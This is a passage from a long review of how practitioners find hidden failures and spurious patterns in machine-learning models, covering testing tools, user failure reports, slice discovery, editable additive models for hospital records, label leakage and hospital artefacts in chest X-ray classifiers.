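Many participants were unfamiliar with the idea of looking for failures that had not yet appeared. Of the participants with moderate or long experience of image models, 75% discussed it only after the interviewers brought it up. Most participants had theories about why the model made its mistakes, but only three proposed testing them directly, for instance by covering part of a picture and running the model again. The rest would have changed the data or the model and checked whether the score improved, but a better score would not have shown whether their theories were right.

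The interviews lasted about an hour and concerned an imaginary model, so someone who did not mention a kind of failure might still check for it at work. But the brief stated that the training pictures came from the web and that the users were blind people in their own homes. If most practitioners do not ask about that difference even when the brief gives them both facts, they are unlikely to ask about a hospital's marker that no one has mentioned.

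### Familiar concerns and suggested ones

Even testers looking for new failures tend to stay near the ones they have already thought of. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Beyond Testers' Biases* by having 20 graduate students test how well ChatGPT could tell whether a text was for or against something. Each student spent half an hour on texts about feminism and half an hour on texts about climate change. A language model helped them write individual test cases in both sessions, and in one they also had Weaver, a tool that suggests what to test.

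Weaver starts from a short phrase such as "climate change" and asks a language model standard questions about it, such as what types there are, what causes it and where it occurs. The answers become new phrases, and Weaver asks about those too. It then shows the tester a few of the phrases, chosen to be relevant to the topic but different from each other.

To measure the range of the students' ideas, Yang and colleagues sorted them into about 40 clusters for each topic, so that rising sea levels and warming seas would count as nearly the same concern. Without Weaver, students increasingly refined old ideas in clusters they had already covered. With Weaver, they listed 57.6% more ideas and covered 47.7% more clusters.

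However, students found about 11 failing tests per session with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect a difference to appear in longer sessions, as testers without help run out of ideas, but they did not test this. Part of the gain in ideas also comes from how they counted ideas, since students with Weaver could add one to the list by selecting a suggestion, while students without it had to come up with their own.

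Weaver's suggestions also drew students' attention away from other concerns. Students who used Weaver tested many more ideas about violence than those who didn't, but they rarely tested ideas about women in science and engineering, which the other students often raised. Working from a list may have discouraged the Weaver users from drawing on their own knowledge.

A language model can anticipate most of what people would think of. Yang and colleagues found that Weaver's lists contained, on average, 91% of the ideas that people had produced for four tasks, including detecting pedestrians and hateful memes. The missing ideas were either combinations, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries, or very specific, such as old photographs in memes. Many artefacts are just as specific. A general list of concerns about chest X-rays might well include age, sex and the type of machine, but probably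 not the habits of one hospital's radiographers. Yang and colleagues also warn that language models may lack the knowledge needed for specialised tasks.

Other tools use similar suggestions to help designers anticipate harm. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several, including AHA! and Farsight. AHA! generates examples of how a system's failure might affect different people, and Farsight retrieves reports of past incidents relevant to what a developer is building. These reports can supply details that a designer would not have imagined, but only for failures that someone has already noticed and reported.

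Few experiments directly compare failures proposed by people with failures proposed by language models. In one of them, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people tried to make a generative AI system misbehave and could use test scenarios written by another model. The generated scenarios exposed a failure on 19.1% of turns and the participants' own on 12.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.165). Participants found the suggestions most useful when they didn't know where to start. Some then wrote their own scenarios in the same style, so suggestions can also narrow what testers try.

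Research on product ideas offers clearer evidence about variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas for new products aimed at college students. Ideas from language models were seven times as likely as people's to rank in the top tenth for appeal to buyers, but they were more alike. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. Generating a great many ideas, which costs almost nothing, brought the models close to the range that people covered. If the same holds for failures, a short generated list would miss concerns that a group of people would raise, while a very long one would miss few of them but give testers far more to check. Unlike product ideas, suggested failures can't be judged by their appeal, because a convincing suggestion doesn't help a tester if the model handles that case well.

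### Reports from users

Developers can also learn about failures from the people who encounter them. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) defines a failure report as a user's description, in ordinary language, of how or why a model went wrong. It resembles a software bug report. One bug report can be enough to locate a programming mistake, but developers need many similar failure reports before they can suspect a pattern, because a single wrong prediction may be a one-off.

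Deblinder, the tool they built, helps developers find these patterns. It extracts key phrases from the reports and places them on a map, with related phrases such as "frames" and "rims" close together and common phrases in larger type. The developer groups reports that seem to describe the same problem and names the group as a hypothesis about where the model fails, such as "glasses with thin frames".

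The hypothesis still needs testing. Failure reports describe only errors, so even after 20 complaints about thin frames, the model may be right about thousands of other people who wear them. Users may also be wrong about the cause. If everyone who complained happened to wear their glasses low on the nose, that might be the real problem. Deblinder therefore lets developers search the web for new pictures that fit the hypothesis and run the model on them. They can also edit a picture, for example by darkening the frames, to see whether the model's answer changes.

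To test Deblinder, Cabrera and colleagues trained a model to detect whether people were wearing glasses, with over 99% accuracy. They showed online workers pictures the model had got wrong and collected 163 explanations. Ten practitioners, most of them doctoral students, then used the tool to form hypotheses about what caused the errors. Seven suspected thin, clear or missing rims, five suspected dark lenses, and four suspected that something was covering the eyes.

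The researchers then added about 670 new pictures to the training data, many showing clear frames or covered faces. At almost every size of training set, these pictures improved the model more than a similar number of ordinary pictures of people with and without glasses. The gaps they had hypothesized in the data were therefore real, although the benefit of filling them shrank as the training set grew.

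The workers in this experiment explained errors that the researchers had already found. In practice, users would have to notice the errors themselves, after the model was in use. A traveller can see at once that a machine has overlooked her glasses, but a patient whose pneumonia a model has missed may not find out for days and cannot say which part of the X-ray caused the error. Cabrera and colleagues therefore recommend failure reports for tasks where the person reporting understands both the input and the output, and suggest that radiologists could supply them for X-rays.

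What users report also depends on what they notice. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and traced the main reliability problems to the surrounding software, its settings and how users had installed it, rather than to flaws in the models. Such problems matter to anyone deploying a model, but they are easy to notice because the system stops or produces an error message. Confident wrong answers come with no such sign, so they are probably underreported in collections like this one.

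### Grouping a model's errors

Slice discovery looks for groups of cases on which a model does unusually badly, without waiting for complaints. Each group, or slice, has something in common, such as photographs of stop signs in snow. Developers could also find slices by labelling every photograph with its weather, location and so on, and comparing scores, but they would first have to anticipate which labels would matter, as Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Slice discovery avoids this by grouping the cases first and then looking for what they share. Plumb and colleagues developed a slice discovery method called PlaneSpot.

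1. It takes images that all show the same kind of object and runs them through the model. For each image, it records the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Images that the model processes similarly have similar embeddings.
2. It compresses each embedding to two numbers, so that every image becomes a point on a plane, and adds the model's confidence in the right answer as a third number.
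3. It groups points that lie close together. The images in a group therefore tend to resemble each other and to have similar confidence scores.
4. It ranks the groups by multiplying each group's error rate by its number of errors. A group of 50 images with 20 errors scores 8, and a group of 10 with 8 errors scores 6.4.
5. A person looks at the images in the highest-ranked groups and tries to say what they have in common.

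Other methods differ at each step. Domino, for example, takes its embeddings from a separate model trained on pictures and captions, so its groups depend less on what the tested model has learned to distinguish.

Slice discovery could expose the shortcut in the marker example. Among the 100 ill patients in the held-out test, the model misses the ten who have no marker. If the embedding encodes the marker, those ten images may form a group, and a person might notice that something is missing from all of them. But if every ill patient had a marker and no healthy patient did, the model would make no errors on the held-out test, so there would be none to group. Slice discovery on held-out data is therefore least able to find the strongest spurious features.

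Describing a group correctly is also hard. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a model correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors might return only the other 10%. A person who saw only those photographs would conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), tested how often people reach false conclusions of this kind. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs in which a model had tried to detect everyday objects, such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. The model's errors were marked, and the students wrote down where the model seemed to do badly in each group. Some groups came from the tools PlaneSpot and Domino, and others were random selections of the model's errors. The random selections served as a baseline,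 since developers without such a tool might browse through the errors.

The researchers then tested the hypotheses by running the model on photographs that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that object in general. They could test only 136 of the 180 hypotheses because they could not find 15 matching photographs for each of the other 44.

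| Source of the group | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Students found the groups from either tool easier to describe than random errors, and their hypotheses matched significantly more of the photographs. But only Domino significantly raised the share of hypotheses that were correct, and about half of those formed with PlaneSpot were wrong. Hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were no more likely to be correct (60%) than hypotheses from the two tools overall (61%). Johnson and colleagues explain that the tools select for errors, so a group can be perfectly consistent and still misrepresent how the model handles similar photographs.

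The students also disagreed about what the groups showed. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from the two tools, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed.

These students knew about machine learning, and the photographs showed things that anyone can recognise. A physician examining misclassified X-rays would have relevant knowledge, but she might also prefer a medical explanation to a trivial one, such as a missing marker. The experiment did not test this. It also excluded hypotheses about rare kinds of photograph because there were too few examples to check them, even though ordinary testing is most likely to miss rare cases.

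More recent methods change what the person does. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm picks out errors that may belong together, and a person confirms whether they show the same pattern. On comments that a model had to classify as toxic or harmless, the best versions needed only 2% to 10% of the available answers to identify several groups with competitive accuracy. However, people had defined those groups in advance, so the study did not test whether anyone would recognise a new pattern.

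*ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a language model to name each group of failures. The language model reads some typical failures from the group, along with pairs that match a borderline failure with a very similar case the tested model got right. These pairs make it harder to mistake a few failures for a general rule. The students in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues had no such pairs, and several asked to see more of the model's results.

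Someone still has to test a suspected failure on new cases, whoever named it. An algorithm that tries thousands of combinations of features will find some with high error rates by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports one search that returned a group defined by three properties, with an error rate of 93%. It treats such groups as candidates, and warns that a long combination is not evidence that each property contributes to the errors.

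Developers who cannot fix a pattern of errors can still warn users about it. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked why earlier attempts to teach users about such patterns had failed to stop them relying on language models too much. They confirmed that large groups of error-prone questions exist. Teaching people about these groups made them better at anticipating when a model was likely to be wrong, but it did not make people and the model more accurate as a team. The researchers concluded that such teaching could still work, but that it depends on better automatic methods for finding the patterns.

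## How do clinicians find patterns in hospital-record models that will not hold in use?

A search that starts from a model's errors will miss any pattern that causes no errors in testing. Models built from hospital records are especially prone to such patterns because the records reflect the treatment each patient received, as well as details such as age, test results and past illnesses. If good treatment has made a dangerous condition look harmless in the training data, it will look just as harmless in the held-out test data. In the best-known case, people noticed the fault by reading a model, and doctors then worked out its source.

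### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one set of patients, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The networks were therefore strong candidates for a clinical trial.

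The project also tried a method that produced readable rules, though these were less accurate than the networks. According to one surprising rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing, so they probably seek help sooner, and hospitals probably admitted most of them immediately, some to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The 2015 paper states more definitely that these patients usually went directly to intensive care.

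To judge the rule, the doctors had to work out what had produced the pattern and whether the same process would exist when the model was in use. Fast, intensive treatment had produced it, but a hospital that followed the model's predictions might send asthmatic patients home as low-risk cases, without that treatment. The pattern was therefore dangerous as a guide to admission, though it would be right for an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care.

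Unlike the marker model in the first section, which fails when it moves to a hospital that marks its films differently, the asthma rule could fail even in the hospital that supplied the data, because using the model would change who gets intensive care. Testing the model on a second hospital's records might not reveal the problem, since doctors there would probably treat asthmatic patients urgently too.

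Caruana and colleagues were certain that the networks had learned the same pattern, although nobody could look inside them to check. They could retrain the networks without asthmatic patients, remove asthma from the data, or relabel every asthmatic patient as a death, though relabeling would confuse receiving care with dying. They did not use the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

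The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but someone could correct this by changing a single weight from negative to zero or positive.

Caruana remarks that anyone could have questioned the rule once it was there to read. But the team needed doctors to explain it. Without their explanation, the team might have dismissed the rule as a statistical accident or accepted it as a medical finding.

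### Reading and editing an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a more accurate kind of interpretable model. The dataset covers 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and describes each patient with 46 features. The model is a generalised additive model with pairwise terms:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b* + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

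Here E[*y*] is the probability *p* that the patient dies. The function *g* converts *p* into log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The constant *b* is the baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and shows how much to add to or subtract from the log-odds at each value. Each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features and is drawn as a coloured grid. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

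The training procedure first fits the one-feature curves, then looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error. It kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, including age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, risk was highest for the youngest, while among the others it rose with age.

Some hypothetical numbers illustrate how a single term works. A patient has a baseline risk of 10%, which is a log-odds of about −2.2. The patient has asthma, the asthma term is −0.3, and the other terms add up to zero.

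| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| 0, after removing the term | −2.2 | 10% |
| +0.3, after redrawing it | −1.9 | 13% |

If the hospital admitted everyone with a predicted risk above 9%, it would send this patient home using the original model but admit them after either edit. Editing one curve leaves the others unchanged. Training also centres each term so that it averages zero over the training patients, so removing a term does not raise or lower predictions overall.

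The data can't show which edit is right. Hospitals treated most asthmatic patients with pneumonia quickly, so there are too few records to learn how dangerous the disease is for them without fast treatment. A physician has to set the value from other knowledge or choose zero as a cautious compromise.

Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data before training does not solve the problem. Features in hospital records overlap, so when one is missing, the curves for related features change to compensate. A model without the asthma feature could, for example, assign some of the same benefit to wheezing, where an inspector would find it harder to recognise. Keeping asthma in the data gathers the effect in one visible term, which a person can then edit.

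Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on this dataset. The additive model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that people cannot easily read. Caruana describes the additive model as equal in accuracy to a neural network, but the comparison did not include one.

Larger models are harder to read in full. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Because nobody could study every term, they suggest sorting the terms by importance, or reading only those that matter most for a given patient. With either method, clinicians could miss a dangerous pattern that affects few people.

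### Patterns that had gone unnoticed

The new pneumonia model had also learned the asthma pattern. It linked both a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease to a lower risk of death, and Caruana says it did the same for heart disease. The rule-based method of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team had not known about those patterns. Repairing a neural network for asthma alone would have left these other patterns in place.

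Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients get care earlier and more intensively, but they recommended further investigation before editing the terms. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) later analysed pneumonia data from 1989 in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. They estimated that the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. Different types of model gave similar results, so the pattern comes from the data rather than from one method.

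Other odd patterns came from how staff had filled in the records. In the pneumonia data, a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, usually means that staff didn't measure it or assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital began testing everyone on arrival, the zeros would disappear, and the model would lose this information about doctors' first impressions.

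The heart-rate curve was high at both ends and flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, the range that includes nearly all healthy people. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. The recorded value was zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had treated rates in that range as normal and entered zero. The model therefore had no evidence about ordinary heart rates. If a hospital's monitors recorded every patient's true heart rate, the model would receive values that were absent from its training data.

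Treatment can also change the shape of a risk curve at the test value where doctors begin it. Lengerich and colleagues reason that the danger of an untreated illness should rise smoothly as a test result gets worse. A sudden jump at a round number, or a fall where medicine predicts a rise, suggests that doctors treat patients differently on either side of that value. In the pneumonia data, the risk of death was lower for patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a level that indicates advanced kidney disease. Lengerich and colleagues built statistical tests to detect these jumps and reversals, but the tests do not identify the cause.

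They then checked the suspected cause against treatment records, which the doctors at the 1990s meeting could not do for asthma. In data from intensive care units at one hospital, the risk of death rose as blood sodium climbed above the healthy range, then began to fall at 150 mEq/L. Patients above 155 were at lower risk than patients at 145. Staff gave more water and electrolytes once sodium reached about 150. For creatinine, a similar fall in risk coincided with more use of continuous dialysis. This is better evidence than a plausible story, but it does not prove that treatment caused either fall. A model that learned these curves could direct care away from the patients who need it most.

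Such patterns can also change without anyone using a model. Lengerich and colleagues compared three versions of the intensive care data, together spanning three decades. In the oldest version, the risk of death rose sharply as blood urea nitrogen went from 20 to 35 mg/dL, but this rise was much smaller in the newer data, probably because treatment had improved. The fall in risk at very high creatinine became steeper over the same period. Physicians may therefore need to recheck a curve that was approved for an earlier decade.

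### Inspecting a whole model

The most detailed account of clinicians checking such a model term by term comes from University Hospital Münster in Germany. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) built a model to predict which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. They used records of 15,589 stays between 2006 and 2019, of which 891 (5.7%) were followed by readmission or death within that time.

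The raw data gave 1,423 features, far too many to inspect. An automatic procedure selected the 80 most useful one-feature curves and added five terms for pairs of features. The paper calls all 85 "risk functions." Three people inspected them: a senior physician who worked in the intensive care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the developer of the model.

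Before starting, they agreed on four kinds of problem to look for. For each function, they discussed what it showed, then decided whether it had any of these problems and whether to remove it. The work took four hours, or about three minutes per function. They found at least one problem in 33 functions and removed 18 of them. Some functions had more than one problem, so the columns below add up to more than those totals.

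| Problem | Functions with the problem | Removed functions with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could tell clearly what it meant | 17 | 10 |
| It contradicted medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| It reflected an artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| It would reproduce unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |

Five of the functions removed as artefacts used partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long a patient's blood takes to clot. One lowered the predicted risk for patients whose longest clotting time in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The inspectors could see a histogram of patients' values beside each curve, and from these histograms they recognised that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The lower predicted risk was an artefact of the earlier procedure for heart surgery patients, so it would not apply to new patients.

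General medical knowledge would not have been enough to reach this conclusion, because the explanation lay in the history of one hospital's measurements. A physician from another hospital might have accepted the curve or rejected it for the wrong reason. Hegselmann and colleagues report that the problem first came up during the inspection, even though they had already cleaned the data with a senior physician who knew the records system well.

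The other removals are harder to assess. The inspectors removed all five pair functions because they could not work out what the functions meant for patients. One combined age with how much the blood's acid balance had varied over three days, which doctors do not normally consider together. Difficulty in understanding a pattern is a reason for caution, but not evidence that the pattern will fail in use. A function that contradicts medical knowledge may be useful, or may just contain noise. One curve showed a raised risk for patients with a moderately low share of red cells in their blood, but a reduced risk for those with a slightly lower or higher share. This bump has no known medical explanation and may have come from chance variation among a few hundred readmissions.

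The inspectors' comments show how uncertain the process was. Most functions had some sign of a problem, so they decided to remove only those with a clear problem affecting many patients. They found it unnatural to judge one measurement at a time, since doctors normally consider a patient's results together and alongside the patient's history. They also tended to make up explanations for the curves without clear evidence, and were more inclined to trust that the model had found something useful when a function was especially hard to interpret.

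The habit of inventing explanations seriously weakens the method, which depends on explaining patterns correctly. The doctors who explained the asthma rule were also telling a plausible story about a surprising result. Clinicians can use such a story to justify keeping a bad curve as easily as removing one. The change in the clotting test was different, because the inspectors could point to a matching shift in the data.

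Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have made different choices, but they did not test this because only one team inspected the model. The team found no unfair differences in care, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the automatic selection might have removed the features that would have revealed them.

Whether the inspection improved the model's predictions depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the patients who will return without flagging many who will not. Random guessing would score about 0.06 here, roughly the share of patients who returned or died. The final test used data from the end of the study period to imitate use on future patients.

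| Version of the model | Area under the precision-recall curve | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 one-feature functions | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| 85 functions, including five pairs | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| 67 functions, after inspection | 0.119 | 0.680 |

The final model did better on both measures than the 85-function model that the team inspected. Hegselmann and colleagues take this as a sign that it will generalise better. But the 80-function model had already done as well as the final model, or better, before anyone inspected it. Adding the five pair functions had lowered the scores, so removing them could account for the whole improvement. When the team also removed 13 of the one-feature functions, the AUC barely changed and the main measure fell slightly. None of these differences is firm evidence, because they are small compared with the variation between training runs, which was about 0.02 on both measures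 for the final model.

The team could remove 18 functions without much loss in performance. The final model performed about as well as one that used all 1,423 features and was too complex to inspect in this way. The researchers also tried the approach on intensive care data from a Boston hospital, where it again matched the more complex method. But they retrained both models on the Boston data, so the result supports the general method without showing whether the curves from Münster would hold elsewhere.

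### Editing the curves

The Münster team only kept or removed whole functions. A physician may instead want to correct part of a curve, such as an unexplained dip, and leave the rest unchanged. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for this called GAM Changer. It displays one curve at a time, and the user can select a stretch and flatten it, replace it with a straight line, force it to keep rising or falling, or set it to zero.

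Two physicians on the research team used the tool on real medical models. One model, built from the records of 26,564 children, predicted which children should get treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its risk curve dipped at body temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician who edited this model suspected that doctors had waited to see how these children responded to fever medicine, and so had treated them too late for the model to count the treatment. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not make feverish children seem healthier than they were. The physician also removed several smaller dips at higher temperatures, and explained, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

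The physician also used medical knowledge to decide what to keep. The curve for breathing rate had a plateau at moderately fast rates, and the physician chose an edit that removed the small dips but kept the plateau instead of replacing it with a straight line. Many children breathe at those rates because of asthma or bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, and most of them do not need treatment for sepsis.

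Wang and colleagues then edited the pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to zero, which they call a conservative choice because one could argue for a positive value. They also changed the age curve, which gave patients over 100 about the same risk as patients 30 years younger. People who live that long may be unusually robust, or there may have been too few of them for a reliable estimate. The physicians did not want to deprive these patients of care without strong evidence that they were at lower risk, so the team raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients.

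This change lowered the model's overall accuracy by 0.0004. Among the 28 patients it affected in the sample, the model now wrongly predicted death for two more who had survived. The tool also showed that women made up an unusually large share of the affected patients, since women live longer. These warnings help show whom an edit will affect, but the accuracy score cannot show whether the edit is right, because the sample came from the same records as the training data, in which asthmatic patients had received fast treatment. Removing the benefit for asthma should make predictions on those records slightly worse, even if it makes the model safer to use.

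People who understand a curve in the same way may still edit it differently. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. The model gave applicants with almost no debt lower scores than those with a little more. Five participants thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of them raised the scores anyway. One expected other features, such as the number of accounts, to capture the lack of experience, and the other did not want to penalize people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert before changing it.

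One participant worried that GAM Changer would let anyone add whatever relationship they wanted to a model. The tool records every edit, lets users reverse it, and shows its effect on different groups of people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards cannot prevent someone from introducing a harmful bias. They also say the real test of an edited model is how it performs in its intended use, and they planned to study the sepsis model in a large hospital.

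### Clues unavailable at prediction time

Some patterns make medical sense but will still fail in use. For example, a model might predict death from a diagnosis of brain death, a link no physician would dispute. But if staff enter the diagnosis only after the patient has died, the model can't use it to warn anyone. Someone who checks the model's curves only for medically implausible patterns would miss this problem.

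Hospital diagnosis codes often cause this problem. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, staff usually assign them for billing after the patient has left, with no record of when a doctor made the diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much such codes can inflate a model's score by training three models to predict deaths in hospital from only the codes for the same stay, using data from 180,640 patients. The models had AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976 on later admissions, higher than those of published models that also used test results, medicines and other information. The strongest predictors included codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

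One important but less obvious feature was a code for a minor injury to the surface of the eye, which helped one of the models predict survival. Ramadan and colleagues' suggested explanation is that staff take the time to record such small problems when a patient is otherwise stable. If so, the code reflected what staff chose to record, and it would not have been available when the hospital needed the prediction.

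They then reviewed 100 prediction studies based on the same family of datasets. Of the 92 that predicted something about a patient's current stay, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that stay, although the datasets' documentation warns against it. The review covered only these datasets, so the rate elsewhere may differ.

To prevent the problem, Ramadan and colleagues recommend choosing the moment of prediction first, and then asking clinicians and data specialists whether each feature would be known by then. A date in the record may not be enough to tell. For example, staff label a condition as present on admission only after they have coded it, so the label does not show that the information was available from the start. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to use the time the computer system stored each piece of information. Codes from earlier hospital visits may be acceptable, as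 long as nobody has revised them since.

A timely clue can also be of little use if it only repeats what the staff already think. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied a sepsis model that many US hospitals use. It scores each patient every 20 minutes from their record, including the tests and treatments doctors have ordered. Using data from 77,582 hospital stays, they measured how well the model did when they counted only predictions made before certain events.

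When Kamran and colleagues counted every prediction up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. But in 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had already ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant blood test before that point. For predictions made before any such order, the AUC was 0.47, no better than chance. The model had flagged only 20% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis before such an order, compared with 79% when all predictions counted.

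The drop may also be partly because early predictions have less information to draw on. But a hospital that wants an early warning needs a model that works before doctors suspect sepsis, and this one did not. The usual test, which stops at the formal criteria, would have missed much of the problem. To choose a better cut-off, the researchers had to know that certain orders mean doctors already suspect sepsis.

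Such clues are harder to remove from written notes, because doctors can express a plan in many ways. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that read notes about 1,956 spine operations to predict which patients would go home the next day, as 438 did. The researchers used dates to exclude notes written too late, but the rest still contained phrases such as "likely home tomorrow" and abbreviations such as "dc" for discharge.

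They used SHAP, the attribution method described in the first section, to find the words that contributed most to the model's predictions on the training notes. If one of these words was also on a list of discharge-related terms they had prepared beforehand, they replaced it with a blank. They then trained a second model of the same kind on the altered notes and tested both models on unaltered notes.

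The second model ranked patients slightly less well, with an AUC of 0.85 instead of 0.88. It identified 57% of the patients who went home the next day, down from 68%, but 66% of the patients it predicted would go home did so, up from 61%. Its probabilities were also more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.071 instead of 0.093. Cho and colleagues take these changes as a sign that the model relied less on the doctors' stated plans. They did not try blanking out random words for comparison, so removing any words might have caused some of the effect.

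The list also limits what the method can find. The researchers blanked out only influential words that were on the list, so they could confirm that the model used a clue they had thought of, but an unexpected clue would stay in place. Their rule for selecting notes may have introduced such a clue. For patients who stayed longer, it excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards, so the cut-off depended on the discharge date, which a hospital running the model on the day of surgery would not know.

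Cho and colleagues also accept that some of the words they removed may be legitimate evidence. A surgeon who writes "likely home tomorrow" has examined the patient. A manager planning the next day's beds could reasonably use a model that uses such notes, but it would be of little help to the surgeon, who already knows the plan.

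## What artefacts have been found in medical image classifiers, and how?

The clinicians in Münster could dispute a curve because it described something they knew, such as a patient's clotting time. An image classifier has no such curves. A typical network for chest X-rays takes in about 50,000 pixels and has nearly seven million internal numbers, none of which means anything to a radiologist by itself. Researchers have still identified some of the artefacts these networks rely on. In the best-documented cases, the artefact came from the place and machine that produced the image, from something a doctor had already done to the patient, or from how researchers assembled the dataset.

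### Traces of the hospital and its machines

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a pneumonia detector that works at one hospital will work at another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but about 1% of the others. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, since most of its images came from portable machines, which staff use when a patient is too unstable to go to the radiology department. Its labels were also broader, because they included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

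Because of this difference, a network that could tell where an X-ray came from could use that as a shortcut, raising its estimate for every patient at Mount Sinai.

A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse when tested on images from Mount Sinai (0.805) or NIH (0.733) alone, where knowing which hospital an image came from doesn't help.

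How much knowing the hospital helps in the mixed test can be estimated from the definition of the AUC, which is the share of pairs of one ill and one healthy patient that a model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. Roughly 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia in that test came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the images, would put about 73% of the pairs in the right order. Most of the other pairs would be ties, so the AUC would be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

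They then trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps showed that it responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The cause may be slight differences in how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images.

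To check that the networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
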